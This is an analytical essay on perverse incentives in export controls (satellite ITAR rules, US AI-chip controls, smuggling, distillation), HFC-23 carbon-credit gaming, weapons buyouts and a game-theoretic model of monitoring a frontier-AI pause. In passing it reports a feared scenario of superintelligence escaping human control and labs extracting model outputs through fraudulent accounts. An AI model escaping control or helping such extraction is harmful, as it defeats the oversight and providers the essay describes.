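| Sudland's policy | Cost of buying | Cost of building |
|---|---|---|
| Free sale | 100 | 120 |
| A ban, with smugglers charging 15 a year | 150 | 120 |
| Free sale, but an even chance of a cut-off that would cost Norland 50 | 125 | 120 |
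| A ban on chips and on the machines that make them, so factories cost 90 | 150 | 170 |
| Free sale again, after Norland has built its factories | 100 | 80 |

The threat of a ban can be enough to make Norland build its own factories. It builds once it puts the chance of a cut-off above 40 percent, even if Sudland has banned nothing. The effect of a ban is also hard to undo, because Norland won't go back to buying at 10 once it has paid for its factories.

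Banning the machines as well makes building so expensive that Norland prefers to buy from smugglers. But the ban also gives Norland a reason to develop its own machines, so the same problem arises at an earlier stage of production.

Sellers in other countries gain too. If Ostland can make the chips for 12, it has no customers while Sudland charges 10, but it can undercut smugglers who charge 15. China found a similar opportunity to sell armed drones.

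A ban still makes sense for Sudland if the benefit of delaying Norland outweighs the harm from the rival industry it creates. Suppose Norland would have bought Sudland's chips for 15 more years. Under a ban, it makes do with worse chips for eight years, until its own industry catches up. Sudland loses 15 years of sales and gains eight years of advantage. The ban is worthwhile if a year of advantage is worth more than about 1.9 years of sales. If Norland planned to stop buying after ten years anyway, the figure falls to 1.25, because Sudland loses fewer sales. But the ban does little good if the crisis Sudland worries about comes in year 12, when Norland no longer needs its chips.

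### Satellites without American parts

An earlier American export control shows how hard these effects are to measure. In 1998 Congress returned commercial satellites to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for exporting weapons, after two American companies allegedly helped China work out why its rockets were failing. In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began marketing an "ITAR-free" satellite, built without the American parts that would have barred it from launching on Chinese rockets.

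American manufacturers' share of the world satellite market fell from 75 to 45 percent in less than two years, according to industry figures in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Satellite Industry Reeling Under New Export Controls* (2000). A later government study found a drop from 63 percent in 1996–98 to 41 percent in 2002–05. Alcatel's share rose from about 10 percent in 1998 to more than 20 percent in 2004, according to The Space Review.

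In *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, Hoffner (2020) argues that people blame the rules for too much. The American share recovered to 69 percent in 2013 under the same rules. The earlier fall coincided with the collapse of the dot-com boom, which bankrupted satellite companies such as Iridium and Globalstar. Europe and China also had their own reasons to develop space industries.

The dates support much of this argument. Satellites often take at least three years from order to launch, and the usual statistics count revenue in the year of launch. A fall within two years of the new rules would mostly reflect orders placed before them, unless the industry was counting new orders. Alcatel's share had doubled before its first ITAR-free satellite launched in April 2005.

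By 2013 Thales Alenia Space, which had taken over the business, had abandoned its ITAR-free line. State Department investigators found that the line's most profitable model had contained controlled American parts all along, because several suppliers had neglected to get licences.

Hoffner's figures don't show that the rules were harmless, since the American share might have been higher without them. In a 2007 government survey, companies estimated that licensing problems had cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales over four years, or about 17 percent of American foreign sales. These companies wanted looser rules, so they had a reason to estimate high. Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011) quotes a manufacturers' representative who thought the controls had clearly hurt the industry but admitted that technology and shifting demand made their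 effect harder to judge.

The rules did not clearly hold China back either. Industry officials told SpaceNews that China's own demand for launches had supported almost all of the development of its Long March rockets.

### Chips designed to fit the rules

American controls on AI chips are a much larger experiment. The United States cut off Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, in 2019. In October 2022 it restricted sales to all of China, covering chips at least as capable as the A100, a 2020 chip from the American company Nvidia, and equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says in ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) that the company had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls. Huang has lobbied against the controls, so he is not a neutral source.

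Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that fell just under the limits. When officials tightened the limits in October 2023, it designed another chip to meet them, the H20. Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China in 2024, most of them these weaker models, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Huawei made about 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips that year. Nvidia's weaker chips undermined the controls, but they probably also reduced Chinese industry's incentive to develop its own chips, because companies that could buy an H20 had less need for Huawei's.

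In April 2025 the United States restricted the H20 too. By then Chinese companies had bought almost $18 billion worth, with about as much computing power as 220,000 of Nvidia's H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Some of this was probably stockpiling, since buyers had already seen the rules tighten once. But Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) attributes a buying rush by Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to demand for chips to run the models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released that January.

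Huawei also stockpiled dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of chips. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC illicitly made almost three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. But Huawei can't turn these dies into finished chips without high-bandwidth memory, which the United States restricted in December 2024. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that a memory shortage would limit Huawei to between 200,000 and 300,000 finished AI chips in 2025, although it could make as many as 1.5 million dies.

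### Smuggled and rented chips

Controls also created a black market, where Epoch AI thinks chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. It estimates that smugglers brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. The estimate's 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The cases behind this estimate add up to about 282,000 H100 equivalents, and two of them account for almost 90 percent of that. In the first, American prosecutors accuse people connected with the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. They allege that most of the servers went to China, but the indictment specifies only $510 million worth that did. The second involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips. Nvidia's auditors could not find about 50,000 of the 136,000 chips that Megaspeed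 had imported, according to *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

Epoch AI reaches a higher total because it assumes investigators and journalists have probably found only about a quarter of the smuggling. That assumption is largely guesswork, but trade statistics also suggest large hidden shipments. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

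Chinese companies can also rent restricted chips in other countries, which has generally been legal. The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026) reports that they lease about 65 percent of data centre capacity in Johor, a Malaysian hub. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's compute. On 16 November 2026 the United States began requiring overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users. It also added licensing requirements for chip sales to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

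Closing these routes should lengthen the delay the controls impose. It should also give Huawei more customers, since every company that loses access to Nvidia chips needs another supplier.

### What China has built

Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to figures from the market research firm IDC reported by Baptista and Pan in *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. Nvidia's shipments fell 44 percent to 678,000, leaving it with 34 percent of the market to Huawei's 28 percent.

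This contradicts Brookings, which said in June that American companies had zero share of the Chinese market. IDC did not specify which Nvidia chips it had counted or whether they included smuggled ones. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 of Nvidia's H200s entered mainland China between December 2025 and November 2026, so legal sales of that chip can explain only a small part of the total.

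Chinese companies are spending heavily on domestic chips. AI Central reports that Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, and that SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, plans to double its 7-nanometre production. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia.

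Counting chips makes Huawei look closer to Nvidia than it is. Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, according to the Hudson Institute. Nvidia also makes far more of them for the rest of the world. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei produces roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia.

McGuire had forecast a similar gap. He assumed that Huawei would make one million chips in 2026, or two million if production grew very fast, and calculated that even two million would amount to only 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power. At its first-half pace, Huawei would ship slightly more than 1.1 million. McGuire attributes the gap to equipment controls, which have kept SMIC from making chips more advanced than 7 nanometres, a level Nvidia's suppliers passed years ago. SMIC is now running pilot production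 at 5 nanometres with older machines, but that doesn't show it can make such chips cheaply or in large numbers.

Huawei may be improving faster than McGuire expected. He thought it would have nothing better than the H200 until its Ascend 960 appeared in late 2027. In September 2026 the company moved the first version of that chip forward to early 2027.

### Learning from American models

According to Brookings, Chinese AI models trail the American frontier by only several months. Based on chip production alone, one would expect a longer gap. McGuire notes that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, a country with one twenty-fifth of the computing power would be a little over two years behind.

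The calculation is crude, because a country can concentrate its chips on a few models, and China doesn't rely only on chips it makes. But it leaves a difference to explain, and American officials attribute much of it to distillation, in which developers train a model on a stronger model's outputs. The stronger model answers difficult questions or shows how to do a task, and the weaker one learns from the examples.

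Distillation can save a lot of computing power because developers can reuse a single compute-intensive answer many times. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used those to improve an Alibaba model.

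In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say the companies extracted billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), often through intermediaries that hid who was asking, and call distillation the core of the companies' strategy. China's embassy in Washington called the accusation an attack on the country's progress, according to WHDH's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

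The evidence that distillation happened on a large scale seems strong. Anthropic separately counted more than 16 million exchanges between its Claude models and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it traced to three Chinese laboratories. It is harder to say how much distillation helped narrow the gap. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

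The public advisory doesn't settle this, because it describes what companies took but not how much worse their models would have been otherwise. It also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, even though OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after both had come out. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3.

Distillation also has limits as a route to independence. It cannot reproduce everything the stronger model can do, and developers still need computing power to train and run their own models. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much could mean waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Distillation can therefore help explain how Chinese companies stay close behind American ones, but it would be less useful for overtaking them.

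Developers outside China also use distillation, so Chinese companies would probably use it even without chip controls. The controls make distillation more valuable to these companies by making their computing power scarce.

### Whether China would have built its own chips anyway

Brookings argues that the controls drove China to self-reliance. After the United States cut Huawei off, the company developed its own advanced phone processor, which it unveiled in 2023. Washington then allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, restricted them in April 2025 and allowed them again that July. By then, Chinese officials had concluded that American supply was unreliable, and they told companies not to buy the chip. Huawei's Eric Xu concedes to customers that Chinese chips are weaker but promises that their supply is assured, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*.

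In December 2025 President Donald Trump approved sales of the H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20. McGuire had said that Beijing was almost certainly refusing the H20 as a negotiating tactic to get better chips, but when they became available, Beijing let in very few. American companies have received approval to sell about 880,000 H200s and similar chips, more than 20 times the number of H200s that Grunewald thinks have arrived. The Institute for Progress estimated that a million would have given Chinese laboratories about four times the computing power that China could manufacture in 2026. China gave up a lot of computing power by turning the chips down, so some of its current shortage is its own choice.

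Other evidence suggests China had already decided to build its own chips. It set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014, and its Made in China 2025 plan, published the following year, aimed to replace imported chips with domestic ones. Huawei announced its first Ascend AI chips in 2018, before the United States cut it off. Brookings itself points out that China kept Visa and Mastercard out of its domestic payments market for years so that a Chinese company could grow, although no American ban had forced it to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found that allowing H200 sales did not seem to change China's push for independence.

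That last finding fits either explanation. China may never have intended to stay dependent, or the earlier bans may have led it to seek independence, as in the last row of Norland's table.

The controls probably changed the pace of China's chip development and the demand for its chips more than they changed its goal. The Chinese government already wanted domestic AI chips before 2022, but companies like Alibaba had little reason to buy them. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes how the ban destroyed Chinese researchers' trust in foreign supply. Developers then had to make Huawei's chips work, and DeepSeek has released software tools to help others use them. This software work may be the controls' most lasting benefit to Huawei, because Nvidia's hold on the market depended partly on the software that developers had built around its chips.

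The equipment controls, however, have kept Huawei from meeting the demand that the chip controls created. Xu admits that the company can't yet supply all its customers in China, so it is unlikely to threaten Nvidia abroad soon.

Whether this trade-off was good for the United States depends largely on when the most important advances in AI arrive. The analyst Timothy B. Lee wrote that a 2025 extension of the controls, which the Trump administration repealed, seemed designed for a world where transformative AI emerges within three to five years. If it does, delaying China even modestly could be worth more than the sales Nvidia has lost. If it takes 15 years, the United States may by then face a large Chinese chip industry that it can no longer cut off.

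## When an agreement pays for the harm it is meant to stop

Governments can also pay for restraint instead of forcing it on others. This can backfire if they pay producers for each unit of harm they remove. If the payment is more than the cost of creating the harm and then removing it, producers can profit by creating more harm to remove.

Let *m* be the payment for each unit, *r* the cost of removing it and *c* whatever the producer loses by creating it. Removing harm that already exists is profitable if *m* > *r*. Creating harm in order to remove it is profitable if

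*m* > *c* + *r*.

The payment should therefore be higher than *r* but lower than *c* + *r*. If the harm costs almost nothing to create, that range is very narrow.

### A waste gas worth more than the product

The best-documented case involves HFC-23, a greenhouse gas. Factories produce it as waste when they make HCFC-22, a refrigerant that is also a raw material for plastics. Making 100 tonnes of HCFC-22 usually produces 1.4 to 4 tonnes of HFC-23. Factories can burn the gas, but most release it unless they are required or paid not to.

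The Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) let industrialised countries meet part of their targets by paying for emission cuts in developing countries. A project earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide it prevented, or the equivalent in other gases. A tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so burning one tonne earned 11,700 credits.

Buyers would pay around $140,000 for those credits, about 70 times what it cost to burn the gas, according to River Resource Hub's *Kyoto's Carbon Offsetting Moves from Tragedy to Farce*. So *m* was about $140,000 and *r* about $2,000. To get the highest possible *c*, imagine a factory that makes HCFC-22 and throws it away. In 2008 the Chinese price of HCFC-22 fell to 8,000 yuan a tonne, or roughly $1,150, and two factories said they could not make a profit at that price. If production cost $1,500 a tonne and 3 percent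 came out as waste, a tonne of HFC-23 required about 33 tonnes of HCFC-22, costing $50,000. The condition is then

140,000 > 50,000 + 2,000,

so the factory could have made money from the waste alone.

China taxed 65 percent of the revenue from these credits, as Munnings, Leard and Bento report in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (2016). The tax reduced *m* to $49,000, slightly below the threshold. But the factory could have made up the difference by selling its refrigerant for just $90 a tonne.

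Letting the share of waste rise was cheaper still, because it cost only some raw materials. A factory making 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year could produce another 150 tonnes of HFC-23 by letting waste rise from 1.5 to 3 percent. The credits for that extra gas would bring in $21 million before tax.

The CDM's rule-makers foresaw both problems and set two caps. A factory could earn credits only on HCFC-22 output up to its highest annual level from 2000 to 2004. The waste it claimed per tonne could not exceed its lowest annual rate in those years, or 3 percent if that was lower. New factories could not take part. The CDM Methodologies Panel, which advised on the rules, warned that owners might configure new plants to produce more waste.

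However, officials had announced the programme in 2003, so factories still had time to raise their caps by producing more. Munnings and colleagues cite Wara, who found evidence that some did.

### What the factories did

Schneider's *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (2011) examined whether the caps had worked. The plant-level figures are in Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a rule-change request based on 19 projects and 163 monitoring reports. Before the scheme, the share of waste at many plants varied considerably from year to year. Once they could earn credits, 11 plants kept it at or just above the capped rate, where a factory would earn the most credits.

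Two plants came close to a natural experiment. Each reached its production cap early and then could not earn credits for a whole monitoring period, however much waste it produced. Both then produced much less waste per tonne. The Changshu plant in China had an average waste rate of 1.1 percent for five months, compared with a lowest annual rate of 1.64 percent before the scheme. If it would have run at 1.1 percent without the scheme, about a third of its credits were for gas it would not otherwise have made.

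A third plant made 15 to 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it reached its cap, then cut production or stopped. It started again on 1 May, the first day of its next crediting year. The CDM Methodologies Panel's *Note on AM0001* found that 12 plants stopped production when they reached the cap.

This evidence comes from only two plants, and the share of waste also depends on a factory's load and the age of its catalyst. But Changshu's output of HCFC-22 was normal during those five months, and it is hard to see why the catalyst's age would have made waste change in step with the crediting periods. It is less clear how much the scheme raised world production of HCFC-22 because, as the panel pointed out, plants in the scheme may have taken sales from factories outside it.

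Schneider and Anja Kollmuss later studied three projects in Russia under Joint Implementation, a similar Kyoto scheme for countries with their own emission targets. The projects destroyed HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride, another greenhouse gas. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) reports that two of the projects followed the CDM's caps in 2008 and 2009 but dropped them in June 2011, backdating the change to the start of 2010. Credits were then selling for more than €10 each.

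Starting in the second quarter of 2011, waste gas rose abruptly to levels the plants had never reached. Most of the increase came from more waste per tonne of product rather than higher output. The third project never had caps, and its waste also rose once it could earn credits. Schneider and Kollmuss estimate that the projects received 28 to 33 million excess credits, or 66 to 79 percent of all credits issued for periods without caps.

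Kollmuss acknowledged in The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'* that researchers could not prove fraud. The plants' records are also unreliable, because in some periods the plants reported burning more HFC-23 than they had produced. Part of the reported increase may therefore not have happened. The excess credits would have harmed the climate either way, because buyers could use them to emit more. Russia's emissions were so far below its target that it did not have to make other cuts to compensate.

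### Whether the scheme still reduced emissions

By July 2015, 19 HFC-23 projects had earned 540 million credits, about a third of all credits the CDM had issued. Defenders of the scheme point out that most of the HFC-23 these projects destroyed would otherwise have gone into the air.

Munnings and colleagues add that the caps also worked against the factories. As demand for HCFC-22 grew, a plant might have released more gas without the scheme than its caps allowed it to claim, so some of the gas it burned earned no credits. They compared 12 projects with three forecasts of what the plants would have emitted. The projects received credits for 41,527 tonnes of HFC-23 in total:

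| Forecast of emissions without the scheme | Tonnes credited but not really prevented | Tonnes prevented without credit | Net effect on emissions (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11,484 | 3,507 | +7,977 |
| Middle | 5,926 | 5,941 | −15 |
| High | 187 | 34,187 | −34,000 |

The middle forecast, in which the two errors cancel almost exactly, uses a growth rate suggested by one expert. The low forecast probably understates the scheme's benefit, because it assumes that factories would have installed burners without payment. Munnings and colleagues know of none in developing countries that did. The high forecast probably overstates the benefit, because it applies the growth rate of the whole industry, including new factories, to 12 old ones. A net effect near zero is therefore plausible, but the range is wide.

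The caps seem to have reduced the abuse. In the middle forecast, about 14 percent of the credits were for cuts that were not real, and in the low forecast 28 percent were. Both figures are far below the Russian estimate of 66 to 79 percent without caps, although the two studies used different methods.

Even if the errors cancelled out, the scheme was an expensive way to destroy the gas. At $12 each, 540 million credits would cost about $6.5 billion. Munnings and colleagues estimated that a burner cost around $13.6 million, so 19 burners would cost about $260 million. Burning the gas at $2,000 a tonne would add roughly $90 million.

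### Lowering or refusing the payment

The 2010 request proposed cutting the credited share of waste to 0.2 percent, but the CDM's rule-makers later adopted 1 percent. The 1 percent limit removed most of the reason to produce extra waste, since factories rarely get below that level. But at $12 a credit, a factory could still earn about $1,400 for each tonne of HCFC-22, nearly the whole assumed cost of making it. Under a 0.2 percent limit, it would have earned about $280, more than enough to pay for burning the gas.

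Calel (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, argued that lower caps would not solve the underlying problem. In his model, a company decides whether to start a polluting project, and the CDM's board then decides whether to give it credits for cleaning up. The board would prefer that the project didn't exist, but once it does, the company will pollute unless it gets credits, so the board does better to issue them. The company foresees this and starts the project. The board can say it will refuse credits, but the company has no reason to believe it. Repeating the game doesn't help, because the company does best by always producing.

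Buyers were more willing to refuse credits than the board in Calel's model. From December 2012, New Zealand barred companies in its carbon market from using HFC-23 credits, and the European Union did the same after April 2013. The European Union could do this because its companies had other ways to meet their obligations. But the factories still produced HFC-23, and many now had less reason to burn it.

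Air measurements show that the problem did not end with the credits. From 1995 to 2014, global emissions calculated from air samples differed from those expected from official reports by an average of only 700 tonnes a year, according to Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025), in *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3*. In 2010 and 2011, CDM projects were destroying almost 10,000 tonnes a year. The close match between measured and expected emissions is good evidence that factories really burned the gas. But it can't show how much they made just to earn credits, because gas that a factory makes and burns never reaches the air.

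The figures began to diverge in 2015. Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* that new programmes in China and India should have cut global HFC-23 emissions by 87 percent between 2014 and 2017. Emissions rose instead, reaching about 16.9 thousand tonnes a year in 2018 and 2019. In 2023, the latest year that Montzka and colleagues cover, they were 14.2 thousand tonnes, equivalent to roughly 210 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Official reports did not account for 11.4 to 12.8 thousand tonnes of that.

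China reported emissions of 0.9 thousand tonnes for the whole country in 2023, but measurements from South Korea put eastern China alone at 5.6 thousand. The difference accounts for about 40 percent of the global gap between reported and measured emissions. For much of the rest of the world, scientists lack the measurements to say where the gas comes from. The gap was still a concern when the Montreal Protocol's parties met in Kigali in November 2026, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

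Factories may have resumed releasing the gas once they could no longer sell the credits. The dates roughly fit, but newer factories had never been eligible for credits, and Montzka and colleagues could not determine the cause. Factories may also have destroyed less than they reported, or an unidentified source may exist. Since 2020 the Kigali Amendment has required its parties to destroy HFC-23 from these factories as far as practicable. The gap suggests that a legal duty to burn the gas may achieve less than paying factories only when they prove they have burned it, though the Russian records show that auditors can approve bad proof.

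As an alternative, Calel suggested that governments pay for the burners directly. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries comply, approved projects in 2026 that include HFC-23 destruction, according to Zawya's *United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects*. If the fund covers only a factory's costs, *m* stays close to *r* and the factory earns nothing by making extra waste, but someone still has to check that it keeps the burner running.

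### Paying states to give up weapons

The same reasoning applies when governments offer a state money, fuel or trade to end a weapons programme. Starting a programme would cost Norland 5, and the weapon would be worth only 2 to it, so Norland would not normally start. But Sudland would lose 10 if Norland got the weapon, so it would be willing to pay 6 to end the programme. If Norland expects this payment, it gains 1 by starting the programme and then ending it.

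The prospect of a reward can also keep an old programme going. Norland would normally close at once a programme that has become worthless and costs 1 a year to run. But if it expects to receive 6 for closing the programme, it may keep it running for almost six years while it waits for the offer.

New programmes should be the rarer problem, because a government has to bear the cost of starting one before it knows whether anyone will pay. In this example, Norland must be more than 75 percent sure of the payment to gain from starting one. If doing so also brings sanctions that cost it 2, Norland loses even if Sudland is certain to pay. Owners of HCFC-22 factories faced much less risk, since they had published rules, a market price and no punishment for producing more waste. The 1994 deal that paid North Korea to freeze its plutonium production may have made the programme more valuable to keep,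 but it can't be why North Korea started building its reactor years earlier.

A payment of 4 would avoid both dangers in Norland's first case. It is more than the weapon is worth, so Norland would give up an existing programme, but less than the cost of starting a new one. Sudland could also promise to pay only for programmes that existed before a certain date, much as the CDM excluded new factories. But Norland can hold out for more, because it knows that Sudland would lose 10 if the talks failed. Sudland cannot buy Norland's disarmament from anyone else, whereas European companies that could not use HFC-23 credits could buy other credits.

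## What a pause on frontier AI would reward

Rivals can also reward each other's restraint by holding back in return. Proposals to pause frontier AI rely on this kind of bargain. No pause agreement exists yet, so predictions about the incentives one would create are based on draft agreements, mathematical models and analogies with older treaties.

### Two proposals

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a halt that could last for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Their main fear is that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would escape human control and cause our extinction. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computation anyone may use to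 train an AI model:

| Arithmetic operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The upper limit is low. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models, but owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into monitored facilities.

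A limit on computation alone would encourage developers to work on better algorithms instead. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a legal training run five years into the halt could match one that takes 243 times as much computation today. The draft therefore also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors can count chips, but they would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to check on research.

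The other proposal, Plan A, comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on it in July. The group's *AI 2040* calls the plan a recommendation rather than a prediction. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. They reach an agreement in 2029, pause development in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and restart it five years later. During the pause, each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips, and developers train models only in data centres the inspectors audit.

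Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as an arms control deal that would let both countries take their time over safety without worrying that the other was racing ahead. But according to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the plan explains how each government could see the other's compute, and destroy it if willing to lose its own, but includes almost nothing about how the two would make decisions together, such as when it was safe to restart. If they disagreed, the country that wanted to wait might look as if it were stalling, and the other would have more reason to prepare in secret.

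### What each country gains by breaking a pause

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, worked out what an agreement like Plan A would need in *Agreements Have a Clock*, published in November 2026. The model has two countries, a leader and a follower about six months behind. Each can pause its work on more capable AI or advance. The payoffs are the same for both:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
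|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

These numbers combine the chance of a catastrophe with the benefits of surviving and of controlling the technology. Survival is worth 1 to each country and full control another 4. The countries share control equally unless one of them advances alone and gets all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI costs a country 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The payoffs are then

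both pause: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5

advance alone: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2

both advance: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0

pause alone: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which a pause strengthens the temptation to race. If its rival is racing, a country gains 0.4 by racing too (1.0 instead of 0.6). If its rival has paused, it gains 0.7 by racing (3.2 instead of 2.5). Even so, both countries do far better if they both pause (2.5 each) than if they both race (1.0 each).

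### How much monitoring the pause needs

If the leader discovers a secret advance in time, it restarts its own programme and both countries end up in the race, worth 1.0 each. If it doesn't, the follower gets 3.2. When the chance of timely discovery is *p*, cheating doesn't pay if

3.2(1 − *p*) + 1.0*p* ≤ 2.5,

which requires *p* to be at least 32 percent.

"In time" means within the response window. Suppose monitoring would uncover a secret programme *m* times a month on average. The chance of at least one discovery within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*), which reaches 32 percent when *mw* is 0.383. With a 12-month window, *m* needs to be only 0.032, or about one discovery every 31 months.

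Monitoring also costs money. In Gan's example, each country pays 27*m* for *m* discoveries a month. A pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so each would rather have no agreement than pay for more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, discoveries a month.

The shortest response window that makes an agreement possible is 0.383 divided by 0.0556, or 6.89 months. With a shorter window, the countries could still deter cheating, but the monitoring would cost them more than the pause is worth.

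### Why time runs out

The follower starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up if the leader stops. At first, about 81 percent of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. As the gap closes, it has less left to copy and must do more of the research itself. Scher and colleagues don't allow for this slowdown when they estimate that an American pause might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company catches up.

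During a pause both countries stop improving their AI, so the gap stays the same. But they keep building data centres, and in the model the amount of compute doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating in month 24 therefore has 16 times as much compute as it had at the beginning. Gan assumes that quadrupling the compute only doubles the speed of research, so the follower's own research would start out four times as fast. Its catch-up time falls, and the leader's response window with it:

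| Month of the pause | Months needed to catch up | Discoveries a month needed to deter cheating | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The last column drops below 1.0, the value of a race, after month 18.9. From then on, neither country would agree to pay for enough monitoring, even if nobody had cheated and the gap between them had not changed.

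The leader may also need time to restart, which would shorten the agreement. It would last until month 14.8 if restarting took one month, and until month 10.9 if it took two. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement would also last only until month 10.9.

### Making an agreement last longer

Cheaper monitoring makes the largest difference in Gan's calculations. If monitoring cost half as much, the countries would need a response window of only 3.45 months, and the agreement would last through month 31.8. After that, too little of a 36-month pause would remain for a cheat to catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries could not reach an agreement.

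The countries could also agree to do the same amount of safety research and check that both were doing it. Otherwise, the follower would learn how to make AI safe only half as fast as the leader. In the model's simulations, the risk of catastrophe in a 36-month pause falls by about a third if the follower matches the leader's research. With the payoffs above, this lowers the risk under a mutual pause from 10 to 6.8 percent and raises the value of the pause from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes slightly less tempting, and each country will give up slightly more to prevent it. Together, these changes make the agreement last until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9.

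An agreement that limited the growth of compute would deal with the cause directly, but it would also restrict the chips that companies need to serve their customers. Scher and colleagues chose not to get rid of existing chips, and they acknowledge that a country could therefore break out quickly. They think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments dismantled both the chips and the factories that make them.

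Agreements are harder between countries that are more alike. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. That is too short for any agreement at the standard monitoring cost, though one could at least begin at half that cost. This may be a problem for the United States and China. The follower in Gan's main example does only as much research of its own as the leader could do with 1.7 percent of its compute. Huawei alone makes about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, and China also has access to smuggled and rented chips. The two percentages don't measure the same thing, but they suggest that China may be a stronger follower than the one in the example.

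### How far to trust the numbers

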